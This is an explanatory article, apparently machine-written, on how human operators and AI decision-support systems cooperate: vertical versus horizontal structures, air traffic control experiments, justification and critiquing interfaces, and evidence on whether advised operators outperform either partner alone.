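# Vertical and horizontal cooperation between a human operator and an AI decision-support system

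## What is the difference between an AI that advises an operator and one that shares the work?

Human-machine cooperation is the study of how a person and a computer program can work on the same problem when both can reason about it. The field developed around supervision, in which one person, the operator, monitors a process such as air traffic, a power plant or a production line. The process keeps changing even when no one acts on it, and the operator intervenes when it strays from its objectives and is responsible for the outcome. A decision-support system is an AI system that works with the operator, and engineers can connect it in two basic ways. In vertical cooperation, the AI gives advice and only the operator can act on the process. In horizontal cooperation, both can act on the process, and a person or a program divides the tasks between them as the work goes on.

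Supervision is mostly decision-making. According to Millot and Vanderhaegen, in *Toward Cooperative and Human Error-Tolerant Systems* (2008), the human tasks range from monitoring and fault detection through diagnosis to fault prevention and recovery. *Man-machine supervision*, from the French engineering reference publisher Techniques de l'Ingénieur, adds that operators look after a complete installation, with its instruments, configurations and operating modes, and that giving them more indicators does not necessarily help. A useful program therefore has to address the operator's own questions about what is going wrong and what to do about it. It also has to keep pace with events, since two aircraft on crossing tracks, for example, keep flying while someone decides what to do.

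### The two structures

Patrick Millot, an engineer at the University of Valenciennes, set out the two structures in a 1988 book on the supervision of automated processes. The AI tools of the time were largely expert systems, programs that apply the kind of rules a specialist would give. Once such a program could reach its own conclusions about a process, the process had two decision-makers that could disagree. Millot aimed to predict those disagreements and, where possible, prevent them. In *Cooperation between Humans and Machines*, Lemoine, Debernard and colleagues (1996), including Millot, diagram both structures and note that the early research dealt with systems with a single operator.

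In the vertical diagram, the operator receives objectives and sends commands to the process, which delivers its production. One arrow carries the operator's requests for assistance to the computer, and another carries advice back. No arrow runs from the computer to the process. If the computer failed, the operator could still run everything, though perhaps more slowly or less well. Guiost, Debernard and colleagues, in *Towards a Multi-sector cooperation in Air-Traffic Control* (2008), point out that the advising machine has the same information about the process as the operator. It has no means of acting on that information.

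The horizontal diagram puts the operator and the AI side by side. Both make decisions and send commands to the process. Above them, a new element, the task allocator, receives the objectives and assigns each task to one or the other. The allocator can be a person (explicit allocation) or a program (implicit allocation). Millot and Vanderhaegen call its position the strategic level, where the work is to plan ahead and decide who does what. The operator and the AI work below it at the tactical level, on the problems at hand. Because the AI's output goes straight into the control system, it has to reason in real time, which an AI in the vertical arrangement can sometimes avoid. But the horizontal arrangement can take whole tasks off an overloaded operator.

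Lemoine and colleagues describe horizontal cooperation as offering help with action in addition to the decision aids of vertical cooperation, so a horizontal system can also advise. The two differ in whether the AI can send a command to the process without the operator having to act. Suppose a program proposes a new heading for an aircraft and the controller only has to press a key to send it. This is still vertical cooperation, even if the controller presses the key with little thought. If the program sends the heading unless the controller objects within thirty seconds, the cooperation is horizontal, because the AI can send the command itself.

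Engineers often say that horizontal cooperation puts the operator and the AI on an equal footing, or on the same hierarchical level. They mean that both have equal power to act on the process, but only for shareable tasks, which either could carry out. Under vertical cooperation, the same person has both the power to act and the responsibility, whereas under horizontal cooperation the operator remains responsible even when the AI acts, for example by turning an aircraft. Air traffic controllers behaved consistently with this in SPECTRA V2, a French simulation from the 1990s in which two human controllers worked with one AI. Lemoine and colleagues found that the controllers who handled the aircraft left about a third of the traffic to the program and kept checking what it did.

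### Levels of automation

Researchers also sort such systems by level of automation, which ranks how much of a task the machine does, from none of it to all of it. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank set out the classic version of this scale in a 1978 report on the remote control of undersea vehicles. *Cooperation between drivers and automation*, a paper on automation in cars, criticises such models for dividing the roles task by task and mainly according to the machine's requirements.

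The level of automation and the structure of cooperation do not determine each other. An advising program might detect a fault, diagnose it, and list and rank the remedies, which is most of the work, but the cooperation would still be vertical. A horizontal system can be fully automatic for an aircraft conflict that the allocator has just given to the AI and, at the same time, entirely manual for the next one, so an average of the two levels would not describe how either conflict is handled.

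Which part of the task the machine does may also matter more than how much it does. In 1999, Mica Endsley and David Kaber tested a range of levels of automation on a simulated task based on air traffic control. Guiost and colleagues report that performance was best when the person worked out the solutions and the machine carried them out, and that it was worse when the two shared the decision than when either decided alone. The best-performing arrangement fits awkwardly into Millot's scheme because the machine acts on the process but makes no decisions. *Levels of automation vs. human-machine cooperation* combines the two ideas, for people who work with robots, by analysing the cooperation first and then choosing the level of automation.

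### What makes it cooperation

Two decision-makers connected to one process cooperate only if they meet two minimal conditions, which the psychologist Jean-Michel Hoc proposed in 1996 and the Valenciennes engineers adopted. First, each agent, whether a person or a program, pursues goals and can interfere with the other over goals, resources, procedures and the like. Second, each agent tries to manage that interference to make the individual activities easier, or the common task when there is one. Hoc added, in a remark quoted by Guiost and colleagues, that the symmetry of this definition can be only partly satisfied. One partner may do most of the accommodating, and with a simple program that partner is the human.

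In this literature, interference is any effect that one agent's goals or actions have on the other's, and it can be helpful or harmful. For example, a controller who moves one aircraft may unintentionally clear the path for another that the AI is guiding, which is helpful. Interference is harmful when both agents want to send aircraft through the same gap. When tasks are independent, there is no interference to manage, and Millot and Vanderhaegen accept that the two agents in a horizontal structure can then work separately.

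Hoc's second condition is harder for a machine to meet than the first. Millot and Vanderhaegen draw on it to distinguish know-how from know-how-to-cooperate. Know-how is the ability to do the task, which includes solving the problem and exchanging information with the surroundings through sensors and controls. Know-how-to-cooperate is the ability to handle interference with a partner and to make the partner's work easier. An expert system has know-how if it can calculate a perfect heading change, but it lacks know-how-to-cooperate if it transmits that change while the controller is busy turning the same aircraft the other way.

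In the vertical structure, know-how-to-cooperate lies in the requests and advice that pass between operator and AI. In the horizontal structure, it lies largely in the task allocator, which has to keep two capable agents from interfering with each other. An allocator that only assigned tasks in turn would match the diagram of horizontal cooperation without meeting the definition of cooperation. Millot and Lemoine (1998), in *An attempt for generic concepts toward human-machine cooperation*, therefore set three conditions for a cooperative decision-support system: enough know-how to solve problems on its own, know-how-to-cooperate, and a suitable organisational structure, which is the only condition settled by choosing between vertical and horizontal cooperation.

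Researchers still use the vocabulary developed for expert systems. *Human-machine cooperation to design Intelligent Manufacturing Systems* applies the two kinds of know-how to one operator and one self-organising production system, and *Applying a Systematic Approach to Design Human-Robot Cooperation in Dynamic Environments* (2024) adapts the same model of cooperation to robots. Other researchers now use the term human-autonomy teaming. In *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming*, Rauffet (2021) distinguishes an autonomous system that works inside the team, as a teammate, from one that stands above it, as a coach. The teammate corresponds to Millot's horizontal partner. The coach fits neither of the 1988 diagrams because it focuses on the people. For example, one of Rauffet's applications monitors the dialogue between two fighter pilots.

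### Three reasons to work together

Millot's structures specify who can act, but not why a second agent is useful. To explain that, researchers draw on Kjeld Schmidt, a Danish researcher who studied cooperation among people at work. They usually cite Schmidt (1991), in *Cooperative work*. *Taxonomy for Cognitive Work Analysis*, an earlier report by Rasmussen, Pejtersen and Schmidt (1990), describes the same ideas with examples from offices, factories and control rooms. Guiost and colleagues apply these ideas to cooperation between people and machines, under three names.

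- **Augmentative cooperation** joins agents with similar abilities because the load is too great for one of them. Several people lift a heavy object together. An operator and an AI split a queue of twenty routine aircraft conflicts.
- **Integrative cooperation** joins agents with different abilities, each of whom supplies a different part of the result. A controller chooses which aircraft should pass behind the other, and a program calculates the exact heading.
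- **Debative cooperation** sets agents with the same abilities to work on the same problem so that they can compare answers. The operator of a power plant and a diagnostic program each name the cause of an alarm, and if the answers differ they look for the reason. Rasmussen and colleagues explain the value of such duplication among people: colleagues who examine one another's reasoning can offset their individual biases.

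The forms of cooperation correspond only loosely to the vertical and horizontal structures. Augmentative cooperation suits a horizontal structure, as Guiost and colleagues observe, because two agents can share a load only if both can carry some of it. Debate suits a vertical structure, because advice arrives while the operator can still reject it. But the forms themselves overlap. Rasmussen and colleagues note that people who work in parallel often bring different tools and skills, so their cooperation is both augmentative and integrative. The same is true of an AI that takes over only the simplest conflicts, since it relieves the operator of some load and specializes in a narrow task.

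### Air traffic control in brief

Lemoine and colleagues recount that the Valenciennes group first tested allocation by a program in the laboratory, on a simulated continuous process, and then applied horizontal cooperation to air traffic control. In the 1990s, France divided its airspace among five control centres, and each centre divided its share into sectors. An aircraft enters a sector over one beacon, a fixed navigation point, and leaves it over another. In between, controllers guide it, putting safety first, then regularity and economy. The main danger is an aircraft conflict, in which two or more aircraft are on course to come closer than the permitted distance.

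Two people manage each sector. The tactical controller watches the traffic, talks with the pilots, and resolves conflicts by ordering changes of heading or level. The planning controller works further ahead. He or she coordinates with neighbouring sectors, so that aircraft do not arrive at the border already in a conflict that nobody can solve, and regulates the tactical controller's workload. When too much traffic is building up, the planning controller can change an aircraft's level before it becomes a problem, or delay it. (The French papers also call the first of the two the radar or executive controller and the second the organic controller.)

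At the time of the experiments, both controllers relied on radar screens and paper strips. Each strip shows one aircraft's flight plan, including its call sign, type, requested level, the beacons on its route and when it should pass each one. The planning controller receives the strip before the aircraft arrives, studies it and hands it to the tactical controller, who keeps the strips in order on a board as the traffic moves. If two strips show the same beacon at the same minute, the aircraft may be in conflict, which a controller can confirm on the radar screen.

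Engineers turned to AI here because the usual remedy for heavy traffic was reaching its limit. When a sector became saturated, the control centre split it in two and assigned a second pair of controllers. But smaller sectors mean more borders, more coordination across them, and less room to resolve a conflict. Lemoine and colleagues concluded that sectors could not shrink any further and that the controllers needed active help.

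Millot's structures have one operator, but an air traffic sector has two controllers, so how well the structures fit depends on the experiment. The Valenciennes group's first air traffic simulator, SPECTRA V1, reproduced only the tactical controller's work, so it paired one person with one AI. SPECTRA V2 and a later platform, AMANDA, had two human controllers.

### One aircraft conflict, handled both ways

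The AI in the SPECTRA simulators was SAINTEX, an expert system for controlling night traffic. At night, traffic is light enough for each aircraft to fly straight from its entry beacon to its exit beacon, which makes its path easy to predict. Suppose two airliners are cruising at the same level, one northbound and one eastbound, on tracks that cross in the middle of the sector.

The first calculations are the same in either structure. SAINTEX projects both tracks forward, finds that the aircraft will pass too close to each other, and classifies the conflict as crossing rather than head-on. It then checks whether it can resolve the conflict. The first version could do so only when both aircraft were holding their level, and only by turning one of them. This pair qualifies, so the program calculates a turn for the eastbound aircraft and a deadline for ordering it.

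In a hypothetical vertical version of SAINTEX, the turn and the deadline appear on the tactical controller's screen as advice. The controller compares them with the rest of the traffic and with things SAINTEX did not take into account, such as the weather, military zones and the habits of pilots. If a storm lies where the eastbound aircraft would go, for example, the controller may decide to turn the northbound one instead. The disagreement takes a few seconds of thought and does not move any aircraft. The controller then gives the order to the pilot, watches the two aircraft pass, and remembers to put the northbound one back on its original heading. SAINTEX saves the controller some calculation, but the controller still does all the judging, ordering, watching and correcting.

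In the horizontal structure, which the engineers built, the conflict first becomes a shareable task. If one of the aircraft had been climbing, the conflict would have stayed with the controller. Next, the allocator assigns it. The tactical controller may do this by selecting the conflict on the screen, or a program may do it when the demands on the controller pass a set limit. The allocator informs both sides so that they do not send contradictory orders to the same aircraft. If the conflict goes to SAINTEX, it handles the remaining steps without the controller. It transmits the turn at the calculated time, monitors the conflict until it is over, and transmits a second order that returns the eastbound aircraft to its course.

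This saves the controller more work than advice can, but an aircraft in the sector is now turning on somebody else's order. If the turn brings it towards a third aircraft that the controller is handling, the two agents interfere in Hoc's sense. Lemoine and colleagues expected such encounters and gave them as the reason the tactical controller must know what the expert system is doing. The storm is a harder case. Under vertical cooperation, the controller's knowledge of the weather entered the decision automatically, because every decision passed through the controller. Under horizontal cooperation, it enters only if the controller thinks of the storm when the conflict is assigned, or checks the program's solution afterwards and can still change it.

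The two structures also differ in what happens if a busy controller does nothing. With an advising AI, the advice goes unused and the two airliners keep flying towards each other. With an AI that shares the work, the outcome depends on who holds the task. If the conflict is already assigned to SAINTEX, the turn happens on time. If it still belongs to the controller, no turn is made, and after the deadline the controller can no longer hand the conflict over because SAINTEX can no longer resolve it. When SPECTRA V1 left the assignment to the controller, every aircraft was initially the controller's responsibility. The strip displayed SAINTEX's proposed turn and its deadline, but SAINTEX was in effect only advising until the controller handed the conflict over.

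## What must the operator and an advising AI tell each other?

Under vertical cooperation, the AI can help or harm the process only by changing what the operator does. Good advice is wasted if it arrives too late or if the operator wrongly rejects it. Designers therefore have to decide what the AI displays, in what form and when, and what the operator must tell it in return.

### Guiding and proposing

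Lemoine and colleagues distinguish two principles for an advising program, which can either guide operators through the problem until they find the solution themselves or propose a solution. For the two airliners on crossing tracks, a program that guides might highlight the pair, show where the tracks meet, and prompt the operator to check which aircraft has free airspace beside it. A program that proposes would display the turn and the deadline for starting it.

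Guiding lets operators maintain and even extend their working knowledge of the process, which they will need if the program fails. But the program has to follow the operator's reasoning and match the operator's level of knowledge, because a hint about the second step is useless to someone stuck on the first. Guiding can also take a long time, so Lemoine and colleagues rule it out in emergencies.

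Proposing solutions is meant for emergencies. Stress can keep operators from reasoning objectively, and time pressure can keep them from finding a solution that a program calculates immediately. But operators who did not work out the solution themselves may not see the reasons for it, and they will reject it if it looks wrong.

### When the operator rejects the advice

Lemoine and colleagues conclude that a program that proposes solutions needs an interface for dialogue and for justifying its reasoning. Operators should be able to check quickly whether they or the program are wrong, and why.

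Suppose a temperature alarm sounds in a power plant, and the program advises the operator to reduce the flow in one circuit within two minutes. The operator rejects the advice, believing the sensor is faulty and the temperature is normal. The program then displays the reading it started from, the fault it inferred, and the effect it expects from the correction. The operator only needs to find the first step in this reasoning that seems wrong. Here it is the reading, so the operator checks it against a second sensor. If the second sensor shows a normal temperature, the program is wrong, but if it shows the same high temperature, the operator is wrong and still has a minute or so to act.

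The check is quick because the disputed step is on the screen. The storm in the air traffic example is harder to catch because the program's data omit it. The heading is correct for the data the program has, so every step it displays would pass inspection, and the controller will find the error only by thinking of something the display leaves out. Another difficulty with the principle is that the program proposes a solution because stress may have impaired the operator's reasoning, but after a rejection the same operator has to judge between two lines of reasoning, with less time than before.

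### Justification on a simulated power plant

Taborin and Millot built an interface of this kind at Valenciennes in 1989. It displayed explanations and justifications graphically for a real-time expert system in the supervisory system of a simulated power plant. Lemoine and colleagues describe it in one sentence and give no results, so their account does not show whether operators settled disagreements faster or more accurately with it.

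A later interface from the same laboratory is better documented. *A Process Method for the Design of "Intelligent" Man-Machine Interfaces* (Kolski, Tendjaoui and Millot, 1992) describes a program called the Decisional Module of Imagery, which sits between an expert system and the operator's screen and selects what to display, when and how. An operator who agrees with a piece of advice acts on it, and one who disagrees can ask for a justification. The program fits the justification's level of detail to the operator's skill, since novices tend to need more.

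*Implementation of AI Techniques for "Intelligent" Interface Development* (Kolski, Le Strugeon and Tendjaoui, 1993) describes how a decision-support program times its messages. The program shows alarms immediately but gives advice only when the operator asks for it or the situation becomes hazardous. The designers delayed advice to prevent what they called "blind trust", in which operators wait for the program's plan and apply it without checking. Operators who have to work out their own plans keep the knowledge they need if the program fails. If the situation is getting worse and the operator will not accept a plan without reasons, the program automatically opens the justification in a second window.

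In effect, the program guides the operator when there is time and otherwise makes proposals. Kolski and colleagues tried it on a simulated cooling circuit in which liquid sodium heated water. One person ran the circuit while the experimenters introduced four faults, three minutes apart.

- **After the first fault**, the situation was mild. The program displayed an alarm and a graph of possible causes but held back its plan, and the subject searched for the cause.
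- **After the second**, the situation was more serious, and the program displayed the plan in words beside the graph.
- **After the third**, the severity rose suddenly, and the program displayed the plan without the graph.
- **After the fourth**, the program predicted a severe situation and displayed the plan with its full justification.

Kolski and colleagues call this a technical validation. It confirmed that the program's 335 rules selected the intended displays. They left evaluation with users, including the program's effect on their workload, for a later phase. That phase would have needed to test whether users can read a full justification in a severe situation, when they have the least time.

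### Reasons that the program may not have

A program can justify its advice only with the knowledge its builders gave it, and some of what an operator needs was never written down. Rasmussen and Goodstein (1987), in *Decision Support in Supervisory Control of High-Risk Industrial Systems*, treat the operator as the designer's representative on site, who must take over when something happens that the designer did not foresee. Manuals usually explain how the equipment behaves but seldom why the designer chose it, which an operator needs to know when deciding whether to override a safety interlock. When plant staff ask the supplier for such reasons, someone often has to search the minutes of old project meetings because the engineer who knew has moved to another job.

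Ten years later, Finnish research by Huuskonen (1997), *Model-based explanation of plant knowledge*, found the same gap in power plants, steel mills, paper factories and the control systems of physics experiments. Design knowledge in particular was missing on site. Huuskonen's prototypes separate two kinds of explanation that operators can easily confuse. One, VICE, explains how an expert system reached its diagnosis of a rotating machine, and another, Justifier, explains why the plant has the design it has. An operator could follow every step of a VICE explanation and still not know whether it is safe to bypass the part identified in the diagnosis.

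The wording of a message can also affect who makes the decision. Rasmussen and Goodstein arrange messages on a range from neutral facts through advice and recommendations to instructions and direct orders. A neutral fact, such as "flow is above the limit", leaves it clear who decides. "Reduce the flow now" also implies, by its form, who has authority and who is responsible. A program with no connection to the controls can therefore still take over much of the decision if its messages read like orders. In *Using Human Factors Methods to Mitigate Bias*, Militello, Diiulio and colleagues (2025) similarly argue that the display of AI advice in medicine can bias the clinician, so designers need to develop the display and the algorithm together.

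### Commenting on the operator's own plan

Guiding and proposing start with the program, but critiquing starts with the operator. The program receives the problem and the operator's solution, then comments on the solution. According to Irandoust (2006), *Critiquing systems for decision support*, the physician Perry Miller first used the word "critic" for such software in 1986. Some critics work out their own solution and comment on the differences. Others check the operator's solution against rules, and can be useful even if they can't solve the problem themselves. The kitchen-design program HYDRA had only 24 rules for critiques, and its general comments helped both amateur and expert designers.

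Critics may also be able to work with incomplete information. Irandoust describes a simulation in which human reviewers acted as the critic and commented on general practitioners' decisions in 87 patient visits. The reviewers asked for more information 90 times, and the doctors supplied it 64% of the time. Even so, the reviewers left 74% of their comments unchanged. They changed the rest and added 15 new ones. Irandoust cautions that a program may be worse than a human reviewer at filling in missing information.

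It is hard to decide when a critiquing program should comment. In one study, designers whose program commented only on request often didn't consult it until the design had become hard to repair. A program that interrupts avoids this delay but can break the user's concentration. Researchers who built such programs suggest interrupting when someone has made a doubtful choice on which later choices will depend. Tone also has an effect. Irandoust reports a model in which emphasising criticism pushes people to look for more alternatives, while emphasising praise makes them readier to accept the plan they have.

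A kitchen designer's plan is on the screen, but a controller's plan may exist only in the controller's head until he or she gives the order to the pilot. Either the controller has to enter the plan first, which takes time, or the critic can comment only after the aircraft has begun to turn. Barry Silverman, who studied critics for many kinds of expert work, pointed out that users in control rooms don't declare one problem finished and then start the next. The program has to infer which problem each action belongs to. A critic also has nothing to comment on if an overloaded operator makes no plan.

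### The blood bank experiment

The best-known test of critiquing comes from blood banks. Before a transfusion, a medical technologist tests the patient's blood to identify the antibodies in it, because the wrong donor blood could cause a dangerous reaction. The technologist rules out candidates one by one and needs independent evidence for the answer. AIDA, the Antibody Identification Assistant, monitored this work. According to Irandoust, it checked for five problems: wrong steps, missed steps, an incomplete procedure, an answer that did not fit the test results, and an answer that was improbable from the start. For example, it would flag a finding of anti-E alone in an Rh-negative patient, which is very rare.

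Guerlain, Smith and colleagues (1995), in *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)*, compared technologists who had the critic with technologists who had no decision support. Across four cases, the group with AIDA made fewer misdiagnoses, a difference that chance alone would produce less than five times in a million. The group with AIDA also did better on the one case that lay partly beyond AIDA's knowledge, but this was only a trend. A longer journal article followed in 1999.

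That experiment compared critiquing only with no help. Irandoust reports another comparison by the same researchers, in which the computer either critiqued the technologist's work or did the task itself. When the program's knowledge was adequate, errors in the final answers did not differ statistically between the two versions. When its knowledge was inadequate, misdiagnosis rates rose by 29% for people using the automated version. Guerlain and colleagues attribute the advantage of critiquing to users doing the task themselves, which gives them a basis for judging the computer's reasoning.

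The result supports critiquing where a program's knowledge has gaps, but it rests on very few such cases. A blood sample also does not change while the technologist thinks, so the experiment leaves open whether a critic would help in an air traffic sector, where aircraft fly closer together while the controller forms a plan.

### Before or after the operator's first judgement

In critiquing, the program comments on a plan and the person also thinks first. Other experiments have varied the order more directly. *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems* (Smith et al., 1997) tested three designs of a flight-planning tool on 27 airline dispatchers and 30 pilots. When the computer suggested a route early in the person's own evaluation, the suggestion influenced how that person assessed the situation and compared the alternatives. This matters for brittleness, a program's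 tendency to fail in situations that its designer did not anticipate. Leaving the final decision to a person is the usual safeguard, but it is weaker than it looks if the program has already shaped the judgement that is supposed to catch its errors.

One remedy is to make people record their own answer before they see the advice. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato et al., 2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays with an AI. Those who answered first agreed less with the AI, whether it was right or wrong, and were no better at telling good advice from bad. They were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. Answering first did not make them slower.

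A more recent trial found little difference between the two orders. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett and colleagues (2025) gave 70 clinicians diagnostic cases and a system built on a large language model. The clinician and the AI assessed each case independently, and the AI then wrote a synthesis that listed their agreements and disagreements and commented on each. Clinicians scored 85% when the AI's opinion came first and 82% when their own came first, a difference that was not statistically significant. They scored 75% with conventional resources. The synthesis is close to what Lemoine and colleagues asked for in 1996, since it directs attention to the disputed points. However, both versions included it, so the trial cannot separate its effect from the effect of having a capable AI.

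### Explanations and wrong advice

Lemoine and colleagues assumed that an operator who could see the program's reasoning would be able to tell when it was wrong. Experiments in medicine give this assumption little support. Roth, in *Considerations in Design & Evaluation of 'Intelligent' Decision Aids*, warns that people's bias towards automated advice often makes them perform worse than they would alone, and cites an experiment by Jacobs and colleagues (2021) in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants with and without recommendations from a machine-learning program. The recommendations did not significantly improve the clinicians' choices, and wrong recommendations with a short, easily understood explanation made them significantly worse.

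*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023) tested the effect on a larger scale, asking 457 clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure. The explanations marked the parts of the chest X-ray the AI had relied on.

| Advice shown to the clinician | Change from the unaided accuracy of 73% |
|---|---|
| Standard AI, no explanation | +2.9 percentage points |
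| Standard AI, with explanation | +4.4 percentage points |
| Systematically biased AI, no explanation | −11.3 percentage points |
| Systematically biased AI, with explanation | −9.1 percentage points |

The explanations recovered only about two points of the loss, and this improvement was not statistically significant. If they had worked as a safeguard, clinicians would have noticed that the biased AI was relying on the wrong things, and most of the loss would have disappeared.

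The kind of explanation an AI gives matters mainly when its advice is right. In *Care to Explain?* (2024), Prinster and colleagues had 220 physicians read chest X-rays with AI advice. For some, the AI explained its advice by marking the relevant region on the X-ray, and for others, by showing similar images from earlier cases. When the advice was correct, physicians were right 92.8% of the time with the marked region and 85.3% with the earlier cases. When the advice was wrong, their accuracy fell to 23.6% and 26.1%, respectively.

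Stating the AI's confidence is a simpler option. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, found that a confidence score helped people trust an AI more when it was likely to be right and less when it was not, but did not make their decisions more accurate. A person can benefit from a warning that the AI is unsure only if they know something the AI does not.

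These experiments score each answer as right or wrong, which may be too narrow a test. *Over-Relying on Reliance* (2025) argues that studies of AI advice in medicine concentrate on trust, reliance, acceptance and performance on the task the AI was trained for, and so miss other ways it can help clinicians. An explanation could, for instance, teach an operator something about the plant that is useful months later. But an operator who has just rejected advice needs to know within minutes who is wrong. A marked region on an X-ray shows where the AI looked but gives the physician nothing independent to compare it with. In the power plant example, the second sensor settled the disagreement, and the program's explanation helped by showing the operator which reading to check.

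## Do operators decide better with AI advice?

Operators decide better on average with AI advice than without it, but often worse than the AI would have alone. Comparing advised operators with unaided ones shows whether the advice helps. Comparing them with the better of the operator alone or the AI alone shows whether it is worth involving both in the decision. A plant that must keep a person in charge for legal or safety reasons may need only the first comparison. Anyone who claims that giving the operator the final say makes decisions more accurate must show that advised operators outperform the better of the two alone.

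### The arithmetic of advised decisions

Suppose an operator names the cause of an alarm correctly 80% of the time and an AI does so 90% of the time. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so the AI is equally likely to be wrong whether or not the operator is. Both are then right in 72% of cases (0.8 × 0.9), only the AI in 18%, only the operator in 8%, and neither in 2%. If the operator sees the AI's answer and chooses between that answer and their own, the choice matters only in the 26% of cases where exactly one of them is right.

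If an operator adopts the AI's answer in 70% of those disagreements, regardless of who is right, the pair scores 72 + (0.7 × 18) + (0.3 × 8) = 87%. That is seven points more than the operator alone would score, but three points less than the AI alone. Following the AI more often would raise the score, but an operator who cannot tell its good answers from its bad ones can only score between 80%, by always ignoring it, and 90%, by always following it.

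Another operator adopts 95% of the AI's right corrections and only 40% of its wrong ones. This pair scores 72 + (0.95 × 18) + (0.6 × 8) = 93.9%, which is higher than either scores alone.

The break-even point lies between these two operators. Let *a* be the share of right corrections that the operator adopts and *b* the share of wrong ones. Compared with the AI alone, the pair loses 18 × (1 − *a*) points when the operator rejects right corrections and gains 8 × (1 − *b*) points when the operator rejects wrong ones. It beats the AI only if

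8 × (1 − *b*) > 18 × (1 − *a*), which means (1 − *b*) / (1 − *a*) > 2.25.

So the operator has to reject wrong corrections at more than 2.25 times the rate of right ones. The indiscriminate operator rejected 30% of each, a ratio of 1. The discerning one rejected 60% of the wrong corrections and 5% of the right ones, a ratio of 12. Beating the unaided operator is far easier, since it requires only that 18*a* exceed 8*b*.

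If the operator's and the AI's errors are independent, the threshold is the AI's odds of being right (9 to 1) divided by the operator's (4 to 1), or 2.25, so it rises as the AI becomes more accurate relative to the operator. In practice, errors are seldom independent, because some cases are hard for both. If both were wrong in 6% of cases instead of 2%, with the same individual accuracies, the threshold would rise to 3.5, and even an operator who always knew when to follow the advice would be right in only 94% of cases.

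An operator can use AI advice poorly by following it too often or too rarely overall, or by failing to tell when it is right and when it is wrong. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) formally separates the losses from these two problems. They need different remedies, because urging operators to trust the AI more, or to trust it less, does not help them spot its mistakes.

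### The flight-planning experiment

Pilots faced this problem in an experiment by Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), reported in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*. The experiment was the pilots' half of the brittleness research that Smith and colleagues summarised in 1997. Thirty airline pilots had to change an aircraft's route in flight, usually because of a storm, and each used one of three versions of a planning program. Ten pilots sketched their own routes while the program worked out fuel, arrival times and altitudes. Another ten could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask for the shortest route within them. For the last ten, the program proposed a route as soon as it detected a problem, but they could still use the other tools.

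The critical case was a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio. The program treated the weather forecast as certain and proposed an eastern route between two severe thunderstorms that might well have merged. One of the ten pilots who could only sketch routes chose that route, compared with three of the ten who could request a route and four of the ten who received it automatically.

With only ten pilots in each group, chance alone would produce a gap as wide as one against four about three times in ten. The reasoning the pilots spoke aloud is more informative. Nine of the ten who received the automatic proposal worked out a different kind of route in detail, more than in either other group, so they were hardly accepting the proposal blindly. But several of them rejected the western alternative because of moderate turbulence late in the flight, saw no other option, and accepted the program's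 route without considering that the forecast might be wrong. One said afterwards that he would have preferred to go west. Layton and colleagues therefore thought the label "overreliance" was too shallow to guide a designer.

Pilots without suggestions also made mistakes. On another flight, four of the ten who sketched their own routes went south of a storm into headwinds, using about 3% more fuel and arriving eight minutes later than they would have on the northern route. Three of the ten had not looked at the winds. Nineteen of the twenty pilots who could get a route from the program went north. The program thus improved decisions when its weather model was adequate and worsened them when it wasn't, and the pilots had no signal of which case they were in.

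### The evidence up to 2023

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after input from an algorithm, so the review is almost entirely about vertical cooperation. It measured differences in Hedges' *g*, roughly the gap between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64, a medium to large effect, but fell 0.23 short of whichever performed better alone, the people or the AI.

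Which partner was stronger made a great difference. When the human alone beat the AI alone, the combination beat both, by 0.46. When the AI was stronger, the combination fell 0.54 below it. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with one research team's experiments, which used the same design and an equally accurate AI on different tasks:

| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Human with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
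| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Someone with no ability to judge the AI could produce the hotel result by following it in 78% of disagreements, chosen at random. The bird result required some ability to judge when to follow the AI, because following it indiscriminately never beats the better partner working alone.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust the AI. Alternatively, people may tend to keep their own first answers, which does little harm when those answers are usually better than the AI's, but a lot when they are usually worse.

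The overall shortfall was also less settled than it first appeared. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the review found no overall effect among its studies from 2022 and 2023, which left open whether better AI was closing the gap.

### What newer studies have added

A follow-up by the same team suggests that it wasn't. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find, screen and code experiments involving generative AI. By 26 October 2026 they had 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier review. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.61), but did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35 (0.18 to 0.52).

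The estimate of the shortfall uses only 171 results, because few experiments measured the AI on its own. When the researchers left out the outlying experiments, a smaller shortfall of 0.20 remained. Outcomes were better where people and AI handled different parts of a task, but this is a correlation across very different experiments, so it may reflect the kinds of tasks that are easy to divide. The researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage of the automated process.

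The benefit to doctors is less certain. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, searched the literature up to June 2025 and found ten eligible studies. In the two that scored diagnosis and management together, AI raised scores by 4.9 percentage points, but the range they would expect in a new setting ran from a loss of 32 points to a gain of 41. Doctors with AI did not always beat the AI alone, and three studies of speed showed no overall difference.

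A randomised trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, shows that operators can miss much of the potential benefit of AI advice. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the 50 physicians had an hour for up to six written cases. Those with access to a language model had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those with conventional resources, but the difference was not statistically significant. On the same cases, the model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians with conventional resources.

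These were written cases that included all the facts. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised evidence comes from such cases, and instead tested suggestions that arrived while the physician was still questioning the patient. This is closer to supervising a process, where the operator judges advice with partial information while the situation changes.

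### Accepting wrong advice and rejecting right advice

Over-acceptance means following advice that is wrong, and under-acceptance means rejecting advice that is right. Researchers also call them misuse and disuse.

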